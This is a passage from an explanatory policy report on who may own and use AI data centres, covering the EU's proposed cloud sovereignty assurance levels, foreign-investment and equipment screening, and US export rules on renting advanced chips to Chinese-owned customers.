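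Most of the Act would apply a year after it entered into force. If the two institutions adopted it in mid-2027, public bodies would have to follow it from mid-2028. The draft still has flaws, such as requiring countries to designate special zones for data centres within six months of its entry into force, half a year before most of the Act would apply.

### Four levels of assurance

The Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

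**Level 1** is the minimum for almost any cloud service that a public body uses. The provider must keep its infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU. A provider controlled from outside the EU must also guarantee that no law requires it to tell a foreign government about software flaws that nobody has yet exploited, because a government that learns of a flaw early can use it to break into systems. China has had such a law since 2021.

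The provider assesses itself against these criteria and publishes a statement that it meets them. A national authority then checks the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized company, whose statement counts throughout the EU without any prior check.

Under **Level 2**, everyone involved in operating the service must also be in the EU, which rules out overnight support from Seattle or Bangalore. The provider needs a certificate under an EU cyber security scheme for cloud services, which the EU has not yet adopted. It must also list every software component and have the source code of non-European ones audited.

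If a foreign company controls the provider, level 2 also requires legal, technical and organisational measures to keep the service running, prevent foreign governments from accessing customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. A European provider with subsidiaries elsewhere must separate itself from them effectively. At level 2 and above, an independent auditor whom the provider chooses and pays must confirm that the provider complies, with a review every year.

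**Level 3** also requires the provider to be owned and controlled in the EU. The draft uses the definition of control in the European Defence Fund law, which is the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. The definition sets no fixed ownership percentage, so a minority shareholder with a veto over strategy might count as having control. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* also mentions criteria for personnel at this level.

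The Commission could make an exception for providers from an "associated" country. That country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It must also have no power to force a provider to disrupt its service or to obtain data in ways that conflict with EU law, and it must keep its own cloud market and public contracts open to European companies. Britain, Japan and Switzerland look like the natural candidates, since they have data protection decisions and the Commission discussed its plans with them. The United States would probably not qualify under its current law, because of the CLOUD Act and its sanctions powers. Its data protection decision also covers only companies that join a particular scheme.

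**Level 4** has no such exception. It requires a certificate of at least "high" assurance and effective control over all the software. The provider must show that nobody outside the EU controls how that software is designed, maintained or developed further. Grosswald cites a Financial Times estimate that the strictest tier, which includes defence, makes up roughly 1% of the public procurement market. That tier would effectively require European hardware as well as software.

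Level 4 could be very hard for AI cloud services to reach. Nvidia's accelerators depend on software that Nvidia writes and controls. If "all software components" includes the drivers and the code inside the chips, no cloud service that uses these accelerators could qualify. Europe has no comparable accelerator.

### What the levels leave out

The levels cover a cloud service that gives access to an AI system, but not the AI system itself or its underlying model. A ministry could therefore put questions to an American model running on a level 3 service. The ownership rule would help protect the questions and answers, and might keep the model available in a dispute with the US government. It would not reveal a backdoor planted in the model during training.

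They also apply only to cloud services. A ministry that puts its own servers in a rented hall is buying a data centre service, which the draft defines separately and does not subject to the levels. A foreign fund could own that hall, even though its staff might be able to reach the ministry's machines.

### Who decides which level a service needs?

Each member state would assess which of its public activities matter to "public order" and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. EU institutions would do the same for their own work. The first assessments would be due a year after the Act entered into force, with new ones every two years. They would cover the sectors in NIS2, such as health and energy, and areas such as defence, justice and policing. Everything else would need only level 1.

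Under the draft, the European Commission would set the method for sovereignty risk assessments of public cloud services, review the results and, if it found a level inadequate, specify a different one with the help of a committee of national representatives. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* is therefore only partly right to report that the assessment will remain within the member states' competence.

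A public body whose current provider fell short of the required level would have up to 12 months to move to another. It could depart from that level if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The draft does not define "disproportionate", so a public body that wanted to keep its American supplier would have good reason to interpret the term broadly.

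Public bodies would have a duty to apply the levels, while providers would have to meet them only as a condition of supplying those bodies. A cloud company could ignore the levels and keep its private customers. That may change, because the Commission could require companies in highly critical private sectors to carry out similar assessments and reduce the risks they find. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) identifies immediate consequences for American cloud companies and enterprise software providers.

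### How far could an American company get?

Suppose an American company serves European governments from its own data centres in Ireland and Germany. Engineers in the United States write its software and handle support at night.

| Level | What it would have to change | Could it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep all customer data in the EU; give the guarantee about software flaws | Probably |
| 2 | Move all operating staff to the EU; obtain the certificate; open its source code to auditors; shield the service from American orders | Uncertain |
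| 3 | Hand control to European owners | Not while it is American-owned, unless the EU recognises the United States |
| 4 | Hand over control of the software too | No |

It could meet Level 1 with few changes, because the data centres are already in the right place and the United States has no general law that makes companies report unexploited flaws to the government.

At level 2, moving the night shift requires only money, but protecting the service from American orders is harder. The company could set up a European subsidiary with its own directors, let customers hold the encryption keys, and keep a copy of the source code in Europe so that the service could run without the parent company. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026 with broadly similar arrangements.

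The Commission argues in its preamble that such tailored services do not solve the core problem of foreign law, but its level 2 criteria are open to foreign-controlled providers that take suitable measures. Encryption can make an order for data useless, at least while the data is in storage, but it does not protect against sanctions. American rules on Cuba and Iran, for example, apply directly to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. No American-owned provider could reach level 2 if auditors read "avoid exposure" strictly, though the largest probably could if reasonable precautions are enough. How auditors read that phrase may matter more commercially than anything in levels 3 and 4, because the Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels.

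The company's ownership bars it from level 3, whatever it does with its buildings or staff. It could still earn money at that level by licensing its technology to a European company. France has already tried this under SecNumCloud, a national label for cloud security whose ideas the Act scales up, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in France and obtained the label in December 2025.

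This arrangement would keep an American parent company off the board, but S3NS would still need updates from Google. If the US government banned those updates, the service would keep running for a time, but unrepaired flaws would accumulate. The licence itself would disqualify S3NS at level 4, because Google would still control the software's development.

### Extra points for European content

The Act would also favour European technology in contracts that foreign companies can still win. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to award some points for a bidder's contribution to European industry. They might consider where the hardware comes from, or whether the bidder uses technology developed in the EU. This would apply regardless of the contract's value, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm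 Eubelius.

The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for European content. The draft says this criterion must not be decisive, but it could decide a close contest. If an American bidder scored 90 of the 105 points for price and quality and 3 for European content, while a European bidder scored 80 and 15, the European bidder would win by 95 to 93. The cap prevents a far weaker bid from winning, but a public body could still pay more or accept a somewhat worse service.

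These points reward industrial policy more than security. A European-made server can have weak access controls, and the bidder would receive the points anyway.

### Building more capacity in Europe

Ownership rules are of little use if nobody in Europe can supply enough computing. The European Commission wants to at least triple EU data centre capacity within five to seven years, which requires growth of 17% to 25% a year. It proposes three measures.

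Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". The authorities would carry out the general environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a baseline permit. A developer would need only the remaining permits for its own site, and the procedure could take no more than 12 months. The baseline permit would not cover the grid connection, which often takes the longest.

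The Commission could also name individual data centres "strategic projects", which may receive public support and EU funds. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria: directly supporting essential public services, having highly sustainable or innovative features, helping the electricity grid, using European chips or servers, and relieving a serious local shortage of computing. The Commission could withdraw the status from a project that stopped meeting them.

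Finally, the Commission would monitor how much computing capacity the EU has, how much it needs and where the gaps are. The draft does not require operators to declare their accelerators for this purpose, so the totals may be rough.

None of these measures contains an ownership test or a minimum security standard. A foreign-owned site with solar panels and a large battery could become a strategic project without qualifying to host a ministry's data above level 1. The factors governments would have to consider when choosing a zone include waste heat and old copper telephone networks but not dispersal, which Britain's five tests also omit.

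### Screening foreign buyers

A government can also stop a foreign company from acquiring a data centre. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews deals that give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in businesses that hold sensitive data, critical technology or certain infrastructure. The list of infrastructure includes data centres at the landing points of undersea cables, but not data centres in general.

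The president can block a deal or reverse it afterwards. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell land in Wyoming where it had installed computers to mine cryptocurrency. The site was within a mile of an air force base that controls nuclear missiles, and Biden cited the risk that the equipment could be used to spy on the base. MineOne had bought the land almost two years earlier and had not notified the committee.

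CFIUS has less power over a foreign company that builds a data centre from scratch, unless the land is close to a sensitive site. This gap particularly affects the largest AI data centres, because most of them are new. In February 2025, the Trump administration said it would seek to extend the committee's authority over new construction.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to get approval before they take more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI and data infrastructure. A deal completed without the required approval is void. Ministers can also call in other deals for review, including purchases of land. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

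In the EU, national governments decide whether to block a foreign investment. A 2019 regulation lets them and the Commission exchange warnings, and it lists data processing and storage among the factors to consider. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a replacement that makes screening compulsory in every member state for a common list of sensitive sectors.

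Governments screen a data centre's ownership when it changes, so they learn little from screening about what happens there later. A government can attach conditions to its approval, such as employing local staff or having regular audits, but it must then check compliance for as long as the owner keeps the site.

### Keeping out foreign equipment

A locally owned data centre can still depend on foreign equipment. Since 2020, section 889 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 has barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. An operator that wants federal business must keep that equipment out of all its systems, including those that serve other customers.

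The US Commerce Department has a broader power, under an executive order of May 2019, to ban or restrict information technology transactions that involve "foreign adversaries", including China and Russia, if they pose an undue risk. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centres ahead of a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. Trade talks do not remove any risk the equipment poses, so operators cannot treat the absence of a ban as a sign that it is safe.

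In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. The government had not published the guidance, so its exact wording and legal force are unclear.

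A rule requiring Chinese chips removes the risk that a foreign supplier has hidden something in the chip or will refuse to provide updates. It also guarantees orders for Chinese manufacturers, so the security reasons for the rule are hard to separate from the commercial ones. An operator that has to use less efficient chips needs more of them, and more electricity, for the same work.

The European draft leaves most equipment risks to a separate revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The United States attaches conditions to the chips it exports, and those conditions may conflict with Europe's demand for freedom from foreign control.

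### Canada, Africa and South-East Asia

Canada relies more on public money than on ownership rules. It announced a C$2 billion strategy for "sovereign" AI computing in December 2024 and added about C$926 million over five years in its 2025 budget. In early 2026 the government invited proposals for AI data centres of more than 100 MW, and it may sign memorandums of understanding for selected projects. The invitation imposes no duty on other operators.

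One of the strategy's first grants shows how loosely a government can use the word "sovereign". Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to help it buy computing in a new Canadian data centre operated by CoreWeave, an American company. The arrangement kept Cohere's work in Canada but would not meet the European test for level 3.

The African Union's Data Policy Framework of 2022 supports more data infrastructure on the continent, but it encourages data to flow between member countries and expresses caution about strict rules that confine data to one country. Its Continental AI Strategy of 2024 calls for investment in computing. Neither document binds data centre operators. If a country has little capacity of its own, banning foreign owners could leave it with no large data centre.

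The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary AI governance guide, also from 2024, that advises organisations on developing and using AI responsibly but sets no ownership test for data centres. ASEAN's planned digital economy agreement is meant to make it easier to move data across borders, which suits a region where Singapore's companies rent much of their computing in Malaysia.

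### The case against the European levels

Cost is the most obvious objection. Providers will have to pay for audits, separate staff and perhaps duplicate systems, and they will pass much of this cost on to taxpayers. The Commission accepts that the Act will create compliance costs, but it expects savings from faster procurement and from replacing 27 sets of rules with one. It also offers to buy cloud services jointly on behalf of national authorities, charging an average fee of about 2%. It expects to need about €6 million a year in fees, which implies joint purchases of roughly €300 million a year, too little to change prices much across the European market.

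Providers also face uncertainty. Inside Global Tech points out that providers won't know which level they need until governments finish their assessments, and that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud in the meantime. The Commission would review the criteria at least every 18 months. This would keep them up to date, but a company that takes two years to build a level 2 service might find that the requirements have changed.

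Governments could assign different levels to the same activity. If Germany assigned level 2 to hospital records and France assigned level 3, an American provider could serve hospitals in one country but not the other. The Commission points to the common method and its power to overrule a national assessment, which should limit these differences. But each use of that power would start a political argument about who decides what a country's public order requires.

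Retaliation is harder for the Commission to answer because it depends on Washington. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named SAP and Mistral among possible targets. The Commission argues that the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement allows exceptions to protect public order, and that friendly countries can qualify for level 3. The legal argument is stronger for defence and policing than for extra points for European hardware. Even if it is sound, an American president could still impose tariffs before the legal dispute is settled.

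### Is a locally owned data centre more secure?

Local ownership reduces the risk that a foreign government will use the owner to obtain data or stop a service. The Nayara case shows that this risk is real. But most of the failures described so far would have happened under any owner.

Domestic ownership does not prevent physical damage to a data centre. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon disabled more than 600 public services and destroyed a storage system holding about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, which had no backup. No foreign company or government was involved. Yandex's Russian ownership did not protect its data centres from Ukrainian drones either.

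Local ownership also does not fully protect data from foreign courts. OVHcloud is a French cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for the French parent to give Canadian police data that it held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law restricts such disclosures, so obeying the order risked breaking French law. Level 2 is meant to address this problem by requiring separation between a European parent and its foreign subsidiaries, which may protect data better than the nationality of the shareholders does.

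A foreign provider is sometimes the safer choice. Ukraine used to require its government to keep important data in the country. It relaxed the rules a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, then copied tax, property and other records to foreign cloud companies, including Amazon, so a missile strike on a ministry's server room could no longer destroy the only copy.

The comparison also depends on which companies are competing. A large American provider can afford hundreds of security specialists, while a smaller European one may have a few dozen. A ministry that switches from the first to the second becomes less exposed to American law but may become more exposed to Russian hackers. The European draft partly addresses this by requiring a security certificate from level 2 upwards. Level 1 requires no certificate, so a small European company with mediocre security could qualify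 on its own word.

Governments can also separate legal control from both location and ownership. Since 2018 Estonia has kept copies of its most important records in a government-owned data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that protects the servers much like an embassy. Luxembourg's authorities cannot enter without Estonia's permission, and an attack on Estonia would not destroy the copies. This works well for a population register but would be much harder to arrange for 50,000 accelerators, so countries that want AI computing still argue about who owns it.

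## Who may use the computing, and who has to check?

US export law applies to American-designed accelerators wherever they are, so a company may need US permission to serve some of its customers even from a data centre it owns. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for data centres abroad that rent more than a modest amount of computing to Chinese companies. Chip suppliers and data centre operators have to find out who the customers are. The rule is already in force, but the issuing agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

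### Renting what you cannot buy

The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced accelerators to China in October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them abroad.

American rules seemed to leave this route open. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, required licences to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Older BIS advice suggested that it did not. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had said that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

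Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian neocloud with its own chips.

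### Trusted sites, quotas and deals

The next approach was to vet the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let the bureau approve a foreign data centre once, after which exporters could ship chips to it without a licence for each sale. Applicants had to disclose their customers and their physical and digital security, and the host country had to promise to keep the technology safe, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This was strictly a condition, because an operator that objected to the disclosures could stay out and wait for ordinary licences.

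The far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Eighteen allies could get chips almost freely, most other countries faced a national cap, and countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a special status that would have let large companies from the United States and allied countries build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

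In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It negotiated with individual governments instead, starting with agreements that month to send large numbers of accelerators to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Mondaq (2026), the agreements set strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Export licences are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot check how rigorous the requirements are.

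The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, closed the approval programme for data centres and removed the export control specific to model weights. Renting an accelerator to a Chinese company may require a licence, but there is no longer a matching control on the finished model.

### What the new rule covers

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing to companies from restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is how US export rules measure a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

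The threshold depends on what a site provides to restricted companies, not on its total size. A 500 MW campus with no such customers is below it, while a 2 MW site that serves them might be above it.

A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Volvo Cars, for example, is a Swedish company whose majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. As the rule is worded, a Swedish data centre would need American permission to rent a large cluster to Volvo.

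Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides the company with models. A French developer that rents a cluster in Norway and sells access to its model to a bank in Shanghai could therefore create a licensing problem for the Norwegian site's operator, who may not know about the bank.

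Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between their own buildings. The threshold applies to the total computing at "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose network connection lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The rule is less clear about whether operators must combine the computing they provide to separate restricted customers, so a cautious operator will assume that they must.

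The check also continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved and the operator may have had no part in the original sale.

The only exclusion is for computing used solely for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. The supplier must send BIS details of the customer and its checks. Katten points out that the rule's preamble appears to contradict the exclusion by allowing operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence.

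### How large is the threshold?

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, from TechCrunch. At 1.3 kW each, 758 chips need an IT load of about 1 MW. Newer chips reach the limit sooner:

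| Chip | TPP, roughly | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 1 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.6 MW |

That is tiny compared with the clusters that leading developers use. The reporting order that Biden signed in 2023 applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. A tenant with 757 H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need more than a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The threshold therefore allows a Chinese-owned company to run ordinary business software but not to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

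The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without taking any of them over it. The company would struggle to train one model across ten buildings owned by different companies, but it could use the 7,000 chips to run finished models for its customers. BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk, and it might use that power against an obvious attempt to split an order.

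### What happens when nobody answers?

The supplier must first obtain "sufficient information" about how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including how it detects direct or indirect ownership from restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a "red flag". Unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead, the law presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

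Most of the rule's effect comes from this presumption. Ordinarily a supplier could say that it had never heard of any Chinese customer. Under the new rule, an operator's failure to identify its customers counts against the supplier, which therefore has a reason to refuse the sale. An operator with a confidentiality agreement must then choose between keeping its customer's identity secret and getting the chips.

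Katten recommends that operators' contracts ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit, suspend or end the service. It also advises lenders to check export compliance before they finance a data centre. Even banks unfamiliar with export controls may therefore start asking operators who their tenants are.

These checks are harder for a co-location operator, which cannot see what its tenants compute. Mondaq warns that operators who only host other companies' servers may have assumed that export controls were someone else's responsibility, and that this assumption may no longer be safe. The practical course is for each tenant to disclose its own customers and accept liability for false answers. A tenant could still lie, and a chain of shell companies can hide an owner from a private operator, which has no power to demand documents.

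Violations can bring civil penalties of about $370,000 each or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison in criminal cases. American officials may struggle to collect a fine from a Malaysian company with no American assets, but they can stop it from buying more chips. For a foreign operator, the rule is a duty under American law that works much like a condition of buying the next generation of accelerators.

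### Five countries with an extra hurdle

Advanced chips shipped to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whatever the quantity and whoever the customer, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. BIS decides case by case, considering each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved companies.

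In the five countries, companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, and each product's name, classification, TPP, quantity and transaction date. American officials will therefore receive a running count of the chips that American companies send to these countries, which none of the data centre registers in Britain, Australia or the EU provides.

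The exemption covers only the additional requirement, so an American company in Singapore still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

### One Malaysian operator, one Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s in Johor and has rented 800 of them since 2025 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer.

The subsidiary's Singapore address makes no difference because its ultimate parent is in China. The 800 chips add up to about 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold. Because the arrangement began before the rule, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying is not enough. A consultant quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months, so an operator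 that applies in December could miss the deadline.

The operator could instead cut the tenant to 757 chips. Giving up 43 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a year, compared with $21 million for losing the tenant. But the transition clause doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing it refers to, so the operator would want BIS or a lawyer to confirm that this means the same 12 million TPP.

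The operator may be able to rely on the exclusion if the retailer uses the chips only to recommend products, but not if the retailer also uses some of them to write product descriptions.

Katten reports that, according to BIS, rules that predate the new one already required a licence where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its capacity. The retailer uses 40%, which is below that threshold. If the operator had owned only 1,500 chips, the retailer's share would have been 53%, and the operator might have been breaking the law before the new rule existed.

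Suppose the operator orders 500 B200s for a Malaysian bank. This order needs a licence simply because the chips are going to Malaysia. The supplier will also ask about every other customer at the site, so questions about the retailer could delay the bank's chips. An American-owned competitor next door could import the same 500 chips for the same bank without this licence, provided its supplier files the monthly report.

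### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale notes that the rule appears to regulate a service provided by foreign companies as well as the export of goods, which conflicts with BIS's earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests that officials once thought they needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed its version when BIS issued the rule.

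BIS can reply that it already had the power to regulate a change in the use of chips that were always subject to American law. This argument is stronger where an operator buys new chips for a Chinese tenant than where it signs a new rental contract for chips it already has. A court may have to decide how to distinguish the two cases.

The claim that existing rules already covered some of these rentals is harder on operators. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls it a retroactive ban going back to 2023, which will surprise companies that had relied on the older advice. In May 2026 BIS had repeated that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence anywhere in the world, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*. But in the same guidance, BIS told genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop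 using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. An operator could reasonably have read that as permission to carry on.

### Bills to locate the chips

These customer checks would not detect chips that had been physically shipped to China. The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported accelerators.

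One proposed method uses the speed of light to check where a chip is. A trusted server in Singapore sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't establish that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays. The method cannot identify who has rented the chip, so customer checks would still be needed.

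In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would write existing chip controls into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. Mondaq reports that senators added versions of all three to their annual defence bill. None had become law by early October. Any that Congress does not pass, alone or as part of the defence bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

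President Trump has also spoken about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear how his comments may translate into policy. Such a limit would undercut the advantage that the November rule gives American operators in South-East Asia over local ones. A Malaysian company that could neither import chips easily nor rent them from an American-run data centre nearby would have to look for Chinese ones.

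### Whose national interest?

The rule's stated purpose is to protect American security, but much of the cost falls on countries that had no say in it. Latiff and Kok reported in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that shares in two Malaysian data centre infrastructure firms fell by nearly 20% on the day after the announcement. In its worst case, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This would be painful for the industry but would have only a small effect on the national economy.

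The conflict is sharper in Singapore. The telecoms company Singtel runs a 6 MW service that it calls a "sovereign AI platform", mostly for public bodies and research agencies. It has yet to install 2 MW of that capacity, enough for about 1,000 accelerators, and will work with the Singapore government to get the necessary American licences. In the Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the economist Ramkishen Rajan observes that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because of where their headquarters are. A Singaporean company serving its own country would face stricter rules than an American one.

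Neither Malaysia nor Singapore has resisted the tighter US controls on AI chip exports. Malaysia's second finance minister said that the country would comply. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other states' export controls but can facilitate American checks there. He also said that it will act against companies that use Singapore to get round such controls.

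On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related entities on its trade blacklist over an alleged risk that they were diverting chips. Megaspeed had earlier said that its business was lawful. Within days, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, The Straits Times reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

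The two countries have their own reasons to cooperate, but they also have little real choice, because their data centres depend on American chips and they have no other source of comparable ones. A reputation for smuggling would hurt them more than losing a few Chinese tenants. BIS also considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so Malaysia's planned disclosure law could help Malaysian companies get theirs.

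### The conflict with Europe's second level

The EU's proposed cloud law would ask foreign-controlled providers at its second assurance level to take measures to avoid exposure to foreign trade controls. The American rule creates that exposure in any European data centre with Nvidia accelerators.

US rules would require an American cloud company in Germany to screen its customers for Chinese ownership. If it ignored them, it could be fined in the United States and lose its supply of chips. If it complied, an EU auditor could conclude that a foreign trade control determined which customers it could serve. On a strict reading of the European draft, the company could not satisfy both the US and the EU.

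The operator could reduce the conflict by running a separate service for European public bodies, with its own accelerators and no other customers. These bodies are unlikely to have a Chinese parent company, so the threshold would not matter for this service. The chip supplier would still have to ask how the site screens its customers, and a defence ministry might object to an American company keeping records of that screening.

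European ownership would not remove the problem. A French-owned data centre with American chips falls under the same rule. If it broke the rule for one private customer, American officials could cut off its chip supply, which would eventually weaken its service to all its other customers. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover chip controls. Extending it to cover them would force operators to break either EU law or the American rule, while Europe has no accelerator of its own to offer them.

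### Is there enough evidence of diversion?

Smuggling and renting need separate evidence, because the rule treats both as ways round the same controls.

The evidence for renting is strong, mainly because companies generally believed it was legal until November and so didn't need to hide it. Reuters reported that some Chinese companies had used South-East Asian data centres to train AI models, and share prices fell because investors knew how much business was at stake. The case for the rule is that if the United States has good reason to keep these chips from Chinese developers, it makes little sense to let them use the chips over the internet.

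The guilty plea in the $160 million Texas case showed that smuggling happens, but nobody knows how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An estimate this uncertain can justify better checks, but it isn't enough to determine whether five particular countries should face a licence requirement for every shipment.

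Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips ended up in use there, according to 2025 figures cited by Head Topics. This gap is popular but weak evidence of large-scale smuggling, because the figures alone cannot separate illegal sales from lawful ones. Wong says most of these chips never enter Singapore and go straight to their final destinations. For example, a company can book a sale in Singapore and lawfully send the chips to a data centre in Texas.

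Physical checks have limits too. Megaspeed was checked on site in June 2025, after its chips had been delivered, and the United States still blacklisted it 17 months later. An inspector can count the chips on site but can't know where they will be a month later, which is one argument for tracking their location.

Even if the rule works as intended, it may speed up China's own chip industry. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Reuters that losing remote access would create a severe short-term shortage for Chinese technology companies but push them to build alternatives. Shares in SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, rose by 7% on the day its customers' shares fell. A temporary shortage could be worth a stronger Chinese industry later if the next few years of AI development are decisive. Otherwise, the United States may have given up customers and influence for little benefit.

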